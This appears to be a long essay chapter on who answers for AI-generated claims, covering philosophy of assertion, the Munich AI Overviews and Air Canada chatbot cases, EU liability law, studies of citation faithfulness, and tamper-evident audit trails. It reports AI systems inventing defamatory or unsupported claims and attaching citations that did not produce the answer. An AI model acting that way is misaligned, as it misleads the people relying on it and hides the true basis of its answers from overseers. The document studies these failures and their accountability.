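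The written reasoning suggested that the models used another method. In 70 per cent of the traces for sentences without context, the model went straight from a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, to the answer "No". Many traces mentioned Moore, but none contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was in a position to assert. Zheng and colleagues infer that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They add that written reasoning need not reflect the computation behind an answer, that all the sentences came from English templates, and that larger proprietary models might behave differently. It would also help to know how well people's judgements as speakers and as listeners agree on the same twelve situations, since people can also apply a rule without working it out afresh.

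Every question was about Robin, so a better score would not have shown that the models commit themselves to anything. A model could describe Robin's obligations perfectly while having none, just as someone can know what a promise requires without having made one. A bad score would not prove that a speaker has no commitments either, since people who have never heard of Moore still owe reasons for what they assert. The results bear more directly on Williams and Bayne's suggestion that models implicitly encode the norms of assertion. They support it insofar as the models recognise breaches, but weaken it if encoding a norm means using it consistently in speaking and listening.

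Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws a stricter conclusion from Brandom, that no behavioural evidence could establish that a machine has undertaken a commitment. A committed speaker has a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it, and where it bears the consequences of losing its entitlement. No benchmark can detect such a position, however capable the model, so more fluent apologies would not make the hospital's assistant answerable for its claims. But behaviour still matters to whether anyone should offer a machine that position, just as adults give children more responsibility as they see what the children can do. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. They would have to give the system something to lose when a doctor withdraws her trust, and, as Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer example shows,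 a recalibration routine would not be enough.

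## Who answers in the system's place

No institution has yet given an AI system anything to lose, so anyone who questions what the hospital's assistant generated about the two drugs has to ask a person or an organisation. They can ask the companies that developed the system, the organisation that deploys it or the professional who acts on its output. Each knows part of what a good answer would contain, but none controls all of it.

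### What each party can know and control

The company that trained the model knows what data it used and can measure how often the model makes mistakes on standard tests. It can also retrain the model, which the others in the hospital's story cannot easily do. But it has never seen the patient's record or the hospital's drug guidelines, so its engineers could tell the patient very little about these two drugs. They also cannot predict a particular sentence, because the model computes each sentence from an input they do not see.

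The assistant's seller and the hospital shape the answer more directly. The seller picked the model, wrote its standing instructions, designed the screen where doctors read the output, and can keep a record of the passages the search returned. The hospital supplied those passages. It also decides which staff may use the assistant and for which questions, and can test it on questions from its own wards before anyone relies on it. But the seller may switch to a new version of the model, or the hospital may let a guideline go out of date, without telling the other.

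Of all these parties, only the doctor knows the patient. The doctor can also open the guideline, call a pharmacist or decide not to prescribe. But fully checking every answer would take up the time the assistant was supposed to save, and the doctor cannot see how the model arrived at its sentence. Professional rules usually make the doctor responsible for the prescription. The doctor therefore has to answer for relying on the sentence, but may be unable to defend the pharmacology in it.

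### Standing behind a machine

Sparrow and Flenady call testifying on a machine's behalf "vouching." The person who vouches takes on the output as their own commitment, in Brandom's sense. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this step because somebody has nearly always taken it already.

A person who vouches for a machine needs some way to tell whether it is working properly. Having watched it perform well over time can be enough, even without a full explanation of its inner workings. The person also needs standing among people who can judge them, such as membership of a profession or a record of sound judgement. The wider community decides whether the person is entitled to speak for the machine, and may later reverse that decision. On these criteria, the hospital's chief pharmacist could vouch for the assistant's answers about drug interactions, but a doctor who joined last week could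 not.

How people use the output also matters. Sparrow and Flenady give the example of a police force that treats a system's predictions as grounds for arresting members of a minority it has long over-policed. Even if an engineer vouches for the system's reliability, that does not settle whether the police should use it this way.

Someone who vouches for a system's output and, when challenged, replies "the machine said so" has offered an excuse. Sparrow and Flenady take this point from the philosopher John McDowell, who distinguishes justification from exculpation. The reply may show why nobody should blame the person for believing the output, but it gives the challenger no reason to believe it too. To justify the claim, the person would have to explain why the machine is reliable on questions of this kind.

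Even that may not be enough. Suppose the chief pharmacist has checked the assistant's answers on several hundred common pairs of drugs against a reference work and found hardly any errors. She then has good reason to believe its next answer about a common pair. But if a colleague objects that this patient's kidneys are failing, her test results don't help her respond, because the objection is about the reasons for this particular answer. A person can vouch for a system because of its record, but to vouch for a particular sentence, they need to know what supports it.

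Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for outputs they never agreed to vouch for and could not check. In a hospital, the doctor is easy to blame in this way because they signed the prescription.

### A commitment owed to one hearer

Even a company that vouches for its chatbot may not owe users what a speaker owes a hearer. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr points out that commitments made in speech are owed to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes that friend the truth and a good reason for the claim, much as McMyler's speaker answers only to the people addressed. A drunk driver, by contrast, answers to everyone. When a chatbot outputs a false statement, the user looks for somebody who owes them an apology or an explanation, but on Löhr's view nobody does. He calls this a *speech act responsibility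 gap*, which can arise even if no one suffers any damage.

Several philosophers have tried to close the gap by treating the chatbot as a proxy. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, for example, hold that such systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Löhr accepts the idea for simple transactions. A customer who orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks has a complaint against Amazon.

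To show where the idea fails, Löhr imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that adapts to its owner over a year or so and comes with a warning in its manual that it will make mistakes while it learns. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians inspect the device and find nothing wrong. The company did not control what Alexa did that evening and cannot find out why. It also has not sold a defective product, because learning from mistakes is part of how the product works. Löhr concludes that Amazon owes the owner no answer for the failure. He argues that we must therefore either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they do not speak at all and that we have no words for what they do.

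A commitment can be owed to a particular person without being owed by whoever produced the words. A clerk who tells a customer that a parcel will arrive on Friday commits the shop, and the shop still owes the customer an explanation after the clerk has left. The manual shows that Amazon would prefer not to answer for early mistakes, but it does not establish whether Amazon may decline to. Most chatbots also do not learn the way Löhr imagines. Their developers retrain them from time to time, and between updates everyone uses the same model, even if it stores notes on individual users.

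Löhr is more convincing when he points out that Amazon can say whether the program works but not why Alexa produced a particular sentence. A company can therefore owe someone an explanation that it is unable to give. Extending responsibility to the chatbot would not help, because it would produce a fluent apology without having any better access to the reasons.

### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the worry about responsibility gaps is misplaced because when AI does harm, too many people are answerable rather than too few. His case rests on what he calls strict answerability. People are answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

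Kiener's main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every precaution. The driver still owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took the danger seriously. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. Parents who have a reason to take their children to the beach today, and don't, have a reason to go tomorrow or at least to apologise. In the same way, the driver's duty to prevent accidents becomes a duty to answer for the one he could not prevent. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of our reactions, not as a proof. David Shoemaker, for one, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement.

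Under strict answerability in Kiener's scheme, a person who took due care can avoid blame and legal redress on that ground, but still has to explain themselves. This is easily mistaken for strict liability, under which a person must pay or accept punishment however careful they were.

With AI, many people meet both conditions. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when the road looks clear and occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Carol wrote the software, and Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes on a foggy day, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility does not divide it. How much each person contributed may affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom the victims should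 approach first. Each person also has duties that depend on their role. Engineers must build in fail-safes, testers must try unusual conditions, interface designers must make the system's state and risks clear, and executives must not let commercial goals compromise safety.

Holding dozens of people answerable is impractical, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests letting someone volunteer. Like David Enoch, he has argued that people can take responsibility by declaring that they do, much as they take on obligations by promising. The declaration gives others permission to hold that person answerable, so they do not have to single anyone out. It has to come from someone involved in developing or using the system, because victims might feel insulted if a stranger made it. Volunteers become answerable, but the declaration does not make them blameworthy, because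 nobody can become blameworthy just by saying so. An organisation could make such a declaration a condition of a job.

The hospital's chief pharmacist did something like this when she agreed to answer for the assistant's outputs on drug interactions. Her declaration also covers a case that strict answerability does not. If the assistant outputs a true sentence that nobody can defend, and the patient recovers, Kiener's condition makes no one answerable because no one has caused harm, but a ward pharmacist who asks what the sentence was based on still deserves a reply.

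The content of the reply also differs. Kiener says that the driver may need to say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. That may well be enough to account for someone's conduct. But a doctor deciding whether to keep prescribing the two drugs together needs evidence about the drugs, which the seller's good intentions don't provide. Volunteering to answer for a claim therefore means nothing unless the volunteer has access to the grounds for it.

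Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), object to the emphasis on knowledge and control. Cognitive science suggests that people often do not know why they act as they do and control their behaviour less than they think, yet we still hold one another responsible. On the accounts they favour, this practice is worthwhile because it makes people more responsible agents in future. They are concerned instead with a gap in vulnerability, because people are exposed to what an AI system does to them but their reproaches do not affect the system.

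This is close to Butlin and Viebahn's point that losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot. But how much someone stands to lose is a poor guide to whether they can answer for what a system says. A junior doctor who relies on a model's output may lose a career over a wrong prescription, while the model's developer may barely notice the complaint. Yet the doctor knows less than the developer about how the model produced that output. A sound arrangement would place the consequences on the people who can find out why the system said what it did and change the system.

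### The Munich judgment

A German case from 2026 tests these positions against a real falsehood. The claimants were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary. The publishing house has twelve imprints and sells its books and magazines through an online shop, while the subsidiary publishes on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). In January, the suggested search produced an AI Overview, a summary that a generative model writes from search results and Google displays with them.

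One version began "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Another cited signs of fraud. The overviews listed typical features of the alleged scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and billing them after phone calls that never took place, and then advised readers what to do. They also linked the publishers to unrelated businesses. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and it did not mention the publishers.

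The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February, the search still produced a very similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. The overview later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious firm.

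On 28 May, the regional court LG München I (2026, 26 O 869/26) granted most of the interim injunction that the publishers wanted. The outcome depended on the distinction between direct and indirect interferers. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a direct interferer causes an infringement itself, while an indirect one contributes to an infringement that someone else commits. German courts had long treated conventional search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, because it only displayed other people's information automatically.

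The court disagreed and held that the overviews were Google's own statements. They summarised and weighed the search results in their own words and under their own headings, and they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to accept the output as its own, whether or not it was at fault. Google could not rely on the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that merely host or index other people's content.

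Google relied on a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, which had excused search engines from checking pages in advance. That court reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that search engine operators have no contact with the people who wrote the pages. LG München I found that neither reason applied to overviews, because people can manage with the links alone and Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. A 2013 decision on autocomplete did not help Google either, because an overview gives an answer, while autocomplete only suggests a question.

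At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and already know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a statement even if further research would expose it as false. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

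The court left open whether Google might have to examine an overview only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. But it refused to limit the duty to *obvious* violations, because that might leave nobody answerable. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims, and under that limit Google could decline to act whenever a claim took some work to disprove. The judges assigned the statement to Google partly to prevent this responsibility gap.

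The judgment bears on Löhr's argument that a company cannot answer for what it neither controls nor predicts. The court asked who offered the service and who could compare its output with the sources, not whether anyone at Google could have foreseen the sentence. That is a better question, because a company can check a sentence against a web page without knowing why the model produced it. The judgment also mostly avoids Sparrow and Flenady's worry about people who are unwilling to vouch for a system's output, because Google could check the overviews even though it had not agreed to stand behind them.

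When the judges weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation, they gave the accusation less protection because it was an opinion produced by an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. The law can therefore attribute a statement to a company without settling whether the model, or anyone else, asserted it.

The court granted only part of what the publishers asked for. It declined to ban a claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because working with one is not disreputable and they had not shown that the claim was false. It also declined to ban a sentence that appeared in neither overview and that readers could at most have inferred. Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were probably true, but failed to. It had pointed to customers' complaints on review sites, but had not shown that it or its AI had checked them in any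 way.

The order forbids Google to repeat the listed claims in such overviews, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. Google must also pay 80 per cent of the court costs, but the order awards no damages. Google had objected that its system no longer displayed the text. The court found this insufficient because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again.

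On 12 June, Google said it would appeal. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) quotes the company as saying the case concerns "specific and narrow errors".

### Other courts, other tests

Another German court took a different view of AI summaries within days. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the regional court Berlin II rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims on 1 June (52 O 62/26 eV). It held that users understand such outputs as summaries of other people's websites, and that the operator only provides the technical framework. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because Berlin considered whether a summary counts as the operator's commercial communication, while Munich considered damage to a reputation. But they disagree about what an ordinary reader takes a summary to be. The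 Munich view fits the facts of its own case better, because adding an accusation that a website does not contain is not summarising it.

Grünecker thinks the Munich court's remarks on complaints may matter more to companies than its finding that the statements were Google's own. If other courts follow them, a provider that receives a complaint will have to check whether the sources support the output, even if the error is not obvious. This duty would be close to the demand that objections be able to change a claim.

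In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the person misled by the chatbot brought the case. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

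British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this a remarkable submission because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that an airline must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, whether on an ordinary web page or through a chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

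Air Canada owed a duty to a particular customer about a particular answer, which is the kind of directed duty that Löhr says a proxy cannot supply. The duty came from the airline's relationship with the customer and existed before the chatbot answered. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about Air Canada's fares, because the chatbot's developer has not sold that person a ticket.

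*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how much liability for a system's output depends on fault and on the reader. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. It output the false claim that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a state court in Georgia ruled for the company in May 2025.

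The court gave several independent reasons. A reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and he could check the claim. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the "actual malice" (knowledge that a statement is false, or reckless disregard for whether it is) that American law requires public figures to prove. Releasing a product that sometimes makes mistakes was not negligent in itself, given OpenAI's efforts to reduce them and to warn users. Walters had also suffered no loss.

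The case would probably have been harder for OpenAI if Riehl had believed the output and printed it. But the court gave weight to warnings, which raises a general problem. Unlike a speaker's "I guess", a standing notice that the system can make mistakes applies equally to its best-supported answers and its inventions, so readers can't tell from it which answers to treat as guesses. If such a notice relieved a company of responsibility, the company could make readers answer for whatever they believed by adding one line of small print.

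### Defective products and a duty of truth

A false output can also injure someone physically, and European law on such injuries is changing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

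The patient who bled after taking the two drugs might have a claim under the new rules. The Munich publishers would not, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data suffered by individuals, and not harm to a company's reputation. Even the patient would face a difficulty, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a severe skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. When a false sentence from a hospital assistant harms a patient, courts will have to decide whether the sentence is a defect in the software or just bad information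 that the software delivered.

All these kinds of liability require an identifiable victim. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell are more concerned with errors too small for anyone to sue over. They call these "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident outputs that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information, and that may gradually degrade what a society knows. They find only limited duties to tell the truth in EU law, most of them specific to certain sectors, so they propose a general duty for the companies that provide language models. Their precedents include the duties of scientists, teachers and librarians, and the German autocomplete case that the Munich court later discussed.

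An obvious objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues want providers to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. This would at least make the decision visible, though voting is a poor way to find out whether two drugs interact. The proposal would cover the many false statements that never lead to a lawsuit, but a provider could comply by making its model more accurate and still have nobody who could tell the ward pharmacist what a particular sentence was based on.

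### Paying without explaining

A court can meet two of the five demands that people can make of a claim, by identifying who answers for it and imposing consequences. Defendants give reasons for the claim only as far as the proceedings require. In Munich, Google had to produce its evidence to defend the accusations, and the judges could see how weak it was. The new disclosure rules may have a similar effect in product cases. But a company that settles early or pays doesn't have to explain anything. Air Canada lost its case without telling the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was.

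Google's explanations in Munich were thin too. The company told the court that the offending text had disappeared after a revision through machine learning, which does not explain why the overview had mixed up the publishers with other firms. After the ruling, according to DW, a spokesperson said that Google invests heavily in the quality of its overviews. That may be true, but it is a general statement about the system and does not address the particular sentences people had complained about.

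The order bars Google from repeating the claims, and a fine may deter it from doing so. But the order doesn't require Google to find out how the error arose or to tell anyone about it. Customers who searched for the shop in January and believed the claims were not parties to the case and may still believe them.

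## Tracing claims to evidence and outputs to their origin

The Munich judges could compare Google's overview with its sources but could not reconstruct how the system had produced it. *Evidence traceability* is the ability to follow a claim back to the sources that support it. *Process traceability* is the ability to reconstruct which model version, instructions, data and human decisions produced an output.

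Either kind of tracing is possible without the other. Suppose the hospital assistant's sentence about the two drugs links to a guideline that says patients may take them together. The doctor can find the evidence in a minute. But if the seller replaced the model last week and kept no record of the change, nobody can establish which version produced the sentence, or why the same question got a different answer a month ago. Now suppose the seller stored everything, including the model version, its standing instructions, the doctor's question and the passages the search returned, but none of those passages mentions the antibiotic. The hospital can then reconstruct how the system produced the sentence but still has no evidence for it.

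### How to check a citation

To check an answer's citations, a person or a program splits the answer into separate claims, finds the passages cited for each claim, and judges whether they support it. Splitting matters because one sentence can contain several claims. For example, "The patient can take both drugs at the usual dose without extra blood tests" contains three, and the cited guideline may support only the first.

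Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used a language model for these steps. The model first rewrote each overview as a list of single claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim made sense by itself. It then compared every claim with the cited pages and assigned one of five labels. A claim passed if a page stated it outright or supported it in broader terms. It failed if the pages disagreed about it, contradicted it or did not mention it. For instance, one overview stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said the spacecraft would only loop around the Moon.

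Automatic checkers make mistakes too. Two annotators checked 100 of these overviews and found that only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but that the program had missed 273 facts. They also reviewed 100 judgements about whether a claim was supported and agreed with 98 of them.

Researchers usually report two scores, following a protocol that the 2023 benchmark ALCE made standard. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines *citation recall* as the fraction of claims supported by their cited sources. *Citation precision* is the fraction of citations that support the claim they accompany.

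Suppose the assistant writes a longer answer with ten claims and twelve citations. The cited passages support seven of the ten claims, so recall is 7/10, or 70 per cent. Nine of the twelve citations support their claims, so precision is 9/12, or 75 per cent. There are more good citations than supported claims because two claims have two good citations each. Two of the three bad citations are the only citations for their claims, and the third is attached to a claim that another citation supports. The remaining claim has no citation.

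Low recall leaves the doctor with claims she cannot check, while low precision wastes her time on pages that do not help. The scores also depend on which claims the checker counts. If it skips the claim without a citation, recall rises from 70 to 78 per cent (7/9) for the same answer. An answer with a perfect score can still be wrong, since a claim can accurately repeat an outdated guideline.

### Supporting a claim or producing it

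A cited passage can support a claim even if the model didn't use the passage to produce it. The model may have learned the fact in training, output it from memory and then attached a passage that happened to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but unfaithful. In their experiments, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful.

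A doctor checking one prescription may not care whether the model used the passage that supports its answer, because the passage is evidence either way. The answer's origin matters when the hospital corrects an error. The chief pharmacist removed the faulty guideline from the assistant's collection so that the wrong answer would stop appearing. If that answer came from the model's training, it may keep appearing, perhaps with a new citation.

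The wording of an answer doesn't reveal where it came from, so researchers alter the passages the model was given and ask again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from the model's own answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

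Planting four words in a passage moved the citation for 9 to 15 per cent of claims across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. Khan and Bhuyan also worked out how often a model would cite the same passage with nothing planted in it, which the original method had not done. In one variant, they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another claim. Between 79 and 90 per cent of the new answers cited that passage, which was not an increase, because all the original answers had cited it too.

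A citation that moves because of four words is poor evidence of where an answer came from. But the experiment does not prove that the model ignored the article about Ledger when it first produced his name. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers take a fact, such as a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and repeat the question. The model relied on the passages if its new answer contains the false date, and on memory if it still contains the original.

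In six small open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims came from memory. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2 per cent in the smallest to 13.3 per cent in the largest. When the false date was two to five years out, 8.5 per cent of the largest model's claims came from memory, compared with 17.6 per cent when the date was more than a century out. The test itself therefore probably adds to the rate, because an absurd date makes the model more likely to depart from the text. In about a quarter of cases, the same model gave both the date from the passage and the one it had learned, and flagged that the source seemed wrong, which is more useful for a reader.

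In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the answers from memory still included a citation. Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying these answers. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks are bound to fail, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. The argument is convincing for everyday use, where memory and passage often agree. But it doesn't explain the experimental result, because the cited passage contained a different date, which a good checker should have noticed.

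Another method is to remove a source and see whether the answer or its citations change, as *ProvenAI* (2026) does. This can miss a source that the model used if a second source contains the same information. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead swaps parts of the model's internal activity between runs to find the components that affect citation. Outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public. Most of these experiments used small open models that are well behind current commercial systems, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often the hospital's assistant would answer from memory.

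### AI search

In June 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported on the Munich judgment and mentioned a recent study that had found errors and unsupported facts in AI Overviews. This was very probably the study that Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, carried out for *The New York Times*. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi entered questions from SimpleQA, a collection of over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi could fully assess 1,609 overviews from early 2026. Of these, 91 per cent gave the correct answer, but only 39 per cent were both correct and supported on every claim. The cited text supported 67 per cent of the individual claims.

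The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *Times* article, describes an overview that wrongly gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page that did not mention the opening, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that the Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version. This answers the complaint about errors better than the one about real searches. The newspaper also reported that the share of correct answers without full support had risen from 37 to 56 per cent when Google moved to a newer model. Webb's breakdown shows that the comparison covers only 158 questions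 and that the percentages are shares of all answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42 and 60 per cent.

Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending queries into Google, more than half of them about sport, and collected 7,583 overviews. They checked 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11 per cent of them. Most of these unsupported claims did not appear in the pages, while 2.7 per cent of all claims contradicted a cited source. Some of the failures may not be Google's, because the researchers could not read cited social media posts and weather pages had often changed by the time they were saved. If the social media posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5 per cent.

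The newest of these studies has the worst results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. Their program found support for 47 per cent of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. In a sample of 100 statements, human readers judged more to be supported than the program did, and correcting for this gives 57 per cent, with a plausible range from 45 to 69. One unsupported statement in Google's overview was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. A further 4,996 factual statements had no citation, and counting those as unsupported would lower the uncorrected figure from 47 to about 33 per cent.

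These studies disagree most on health, where Xu and colleagues found support for 95 per cent of claims. Their figure comes from only 74 overviews, and the popular searches behind them were probably much simpler than Agnoli and colleagues' questions, which averaged 44 words. Xu and colleagues also searched the full text of every page an overview cited anywhere, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages cited for the particular statement, and Oumi used only the passages the links pointed to. A claim can therefore pass the first check and fail the others. The stricter checks are closer to what readers do, since few would read eight whole pages to find support for one sentence.

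Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written, and found that better-supported overviews were no more accurate. Those without any citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that the model produces its answers largely from memory and adds the citations afterwards, but the study could not test this. Good citations still help patients check an overview, but these results give no reason to think a well-cited overview is more likely to be right.

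### Research reports

Some AI tools search the web dozens of times and then write a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on this task, using 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, more than 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. Readers who check only that a source exists would therefore miss most of the failures.

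Raising the maximum number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 cut the share of supported facts from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models now have successors. The method was strict, because it treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. This may explain some of the failures, but the same rule applied at both limits, so the comparison between them is more informative than the individual percentages.

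Scores vary widely between tests of this kind. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality in one recent test, which used tasks from users of the search company Perplexity. It also points out that most such tests do not check whether the cited web addresses exist.

Research tools often divide the work among several *agents*, models with separate tasks. One searches, another writes notes, and an orchestrator compiles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent received with what it passed on in three open systems, using 20 research questions. Agents that summarised a single document rarely made mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that merged the results of a whole search made mistakes in 62 per cent of the sentences sampled. The researchers traced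 85 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About a third of the orchestrator's errors were claims with no basis in what it had received, and the rest were lost or misplaced citations. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material, and giving it original excerpts instead of notes, raised citation recall by 5 per cent.

### What an audit trail records

Hirsch and colleagues could locate these errors because they had the inputs and outputs of every agent. Few organisations keep such records. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe that the relevant details are usually scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails. They imagine a health system whose assistant drafts notes after each visit. Months later, the safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results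 got their follow-up late, often when a doctor had used the assistant. To find out whether the assistant contributed to the delays, the office needs to know which version was running at each visit, how its instructions had changed, and how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unedited.

Their solution is an *audit trail*, a chronological record of technical events and human decisions that makes later tampering detectable. It begins during development, when the company training a model records the source and licence of each part of the training data, how it filtered the data, and which tests justified the release. The seller of the hospital's assistant would record exactly which model it chose and what restrictions came with that model. It would also give version numbers to the standing instructions and the document collection, since changing either can alter answers as much as further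 training can.

At deployment, the trail records which version went live on which wards, its search settings and safety filters, and who may change the assistant or switch it off. After that, it records when people used the assistant, and any complaints, incidents and repairs. In the case of the patient's bleeding, for example, it should show who reported the problem, what evidence the pharmacist consulted and when the guideline was removed from the collection.

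Ordinary software logs contain some of this, but they tend to leave out human decisions. Ojewale and colleagues therefore add entries for approvals, exceptions to the rules and formal statements, such as one that a dataset's licence permits its use. Each entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons and any conditions. If the medicines committee approved the assistant for adult wards only, the trail would show that nobody had approved it for paediatrics. These entries may be the most useful ones for someone with a complaint, because they identify a person to ask.

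### How tampering shows

An audit trail is poor evidence if the people it might embarrass can quietly edit it. Ojewale and colleagues' prototype prevents this with a *hash function*, a procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, and its own fingerprint covers both its contents and that earlier fingerprint:

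fingerprint of entry 41 = hash(contents of entry 41 + fingerprint of entry 40)

Suppose that after the patient has bled, someone at the seller rewrites entry 40 to name a newer guideline. An auditor who recomputes the entry's fingerprint will find that it no longer matches the stored one. If the culprit replaces the stored fingerprint too, entry 41 still contains the old one, so they have to redo every later entry as well.

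Someone who controls the whole file can do that quickly with a computer. They could also delete the most recent entries without breaking the chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using digital signatures and regularly depositing a fingerprint with an outside service. If the hospital received the latest fingerprint last night, the seller can't change any entry made before then without being found out. None of these methods can detect an event that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start.

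If the companies involved don't want to show each other their records, the model's developer can publish a signed reference to an entry, with the version number and a fingerprint of the file, and keep the file private. An auditor who later gets access to the file can use the fingerprint to check whether it is the original.

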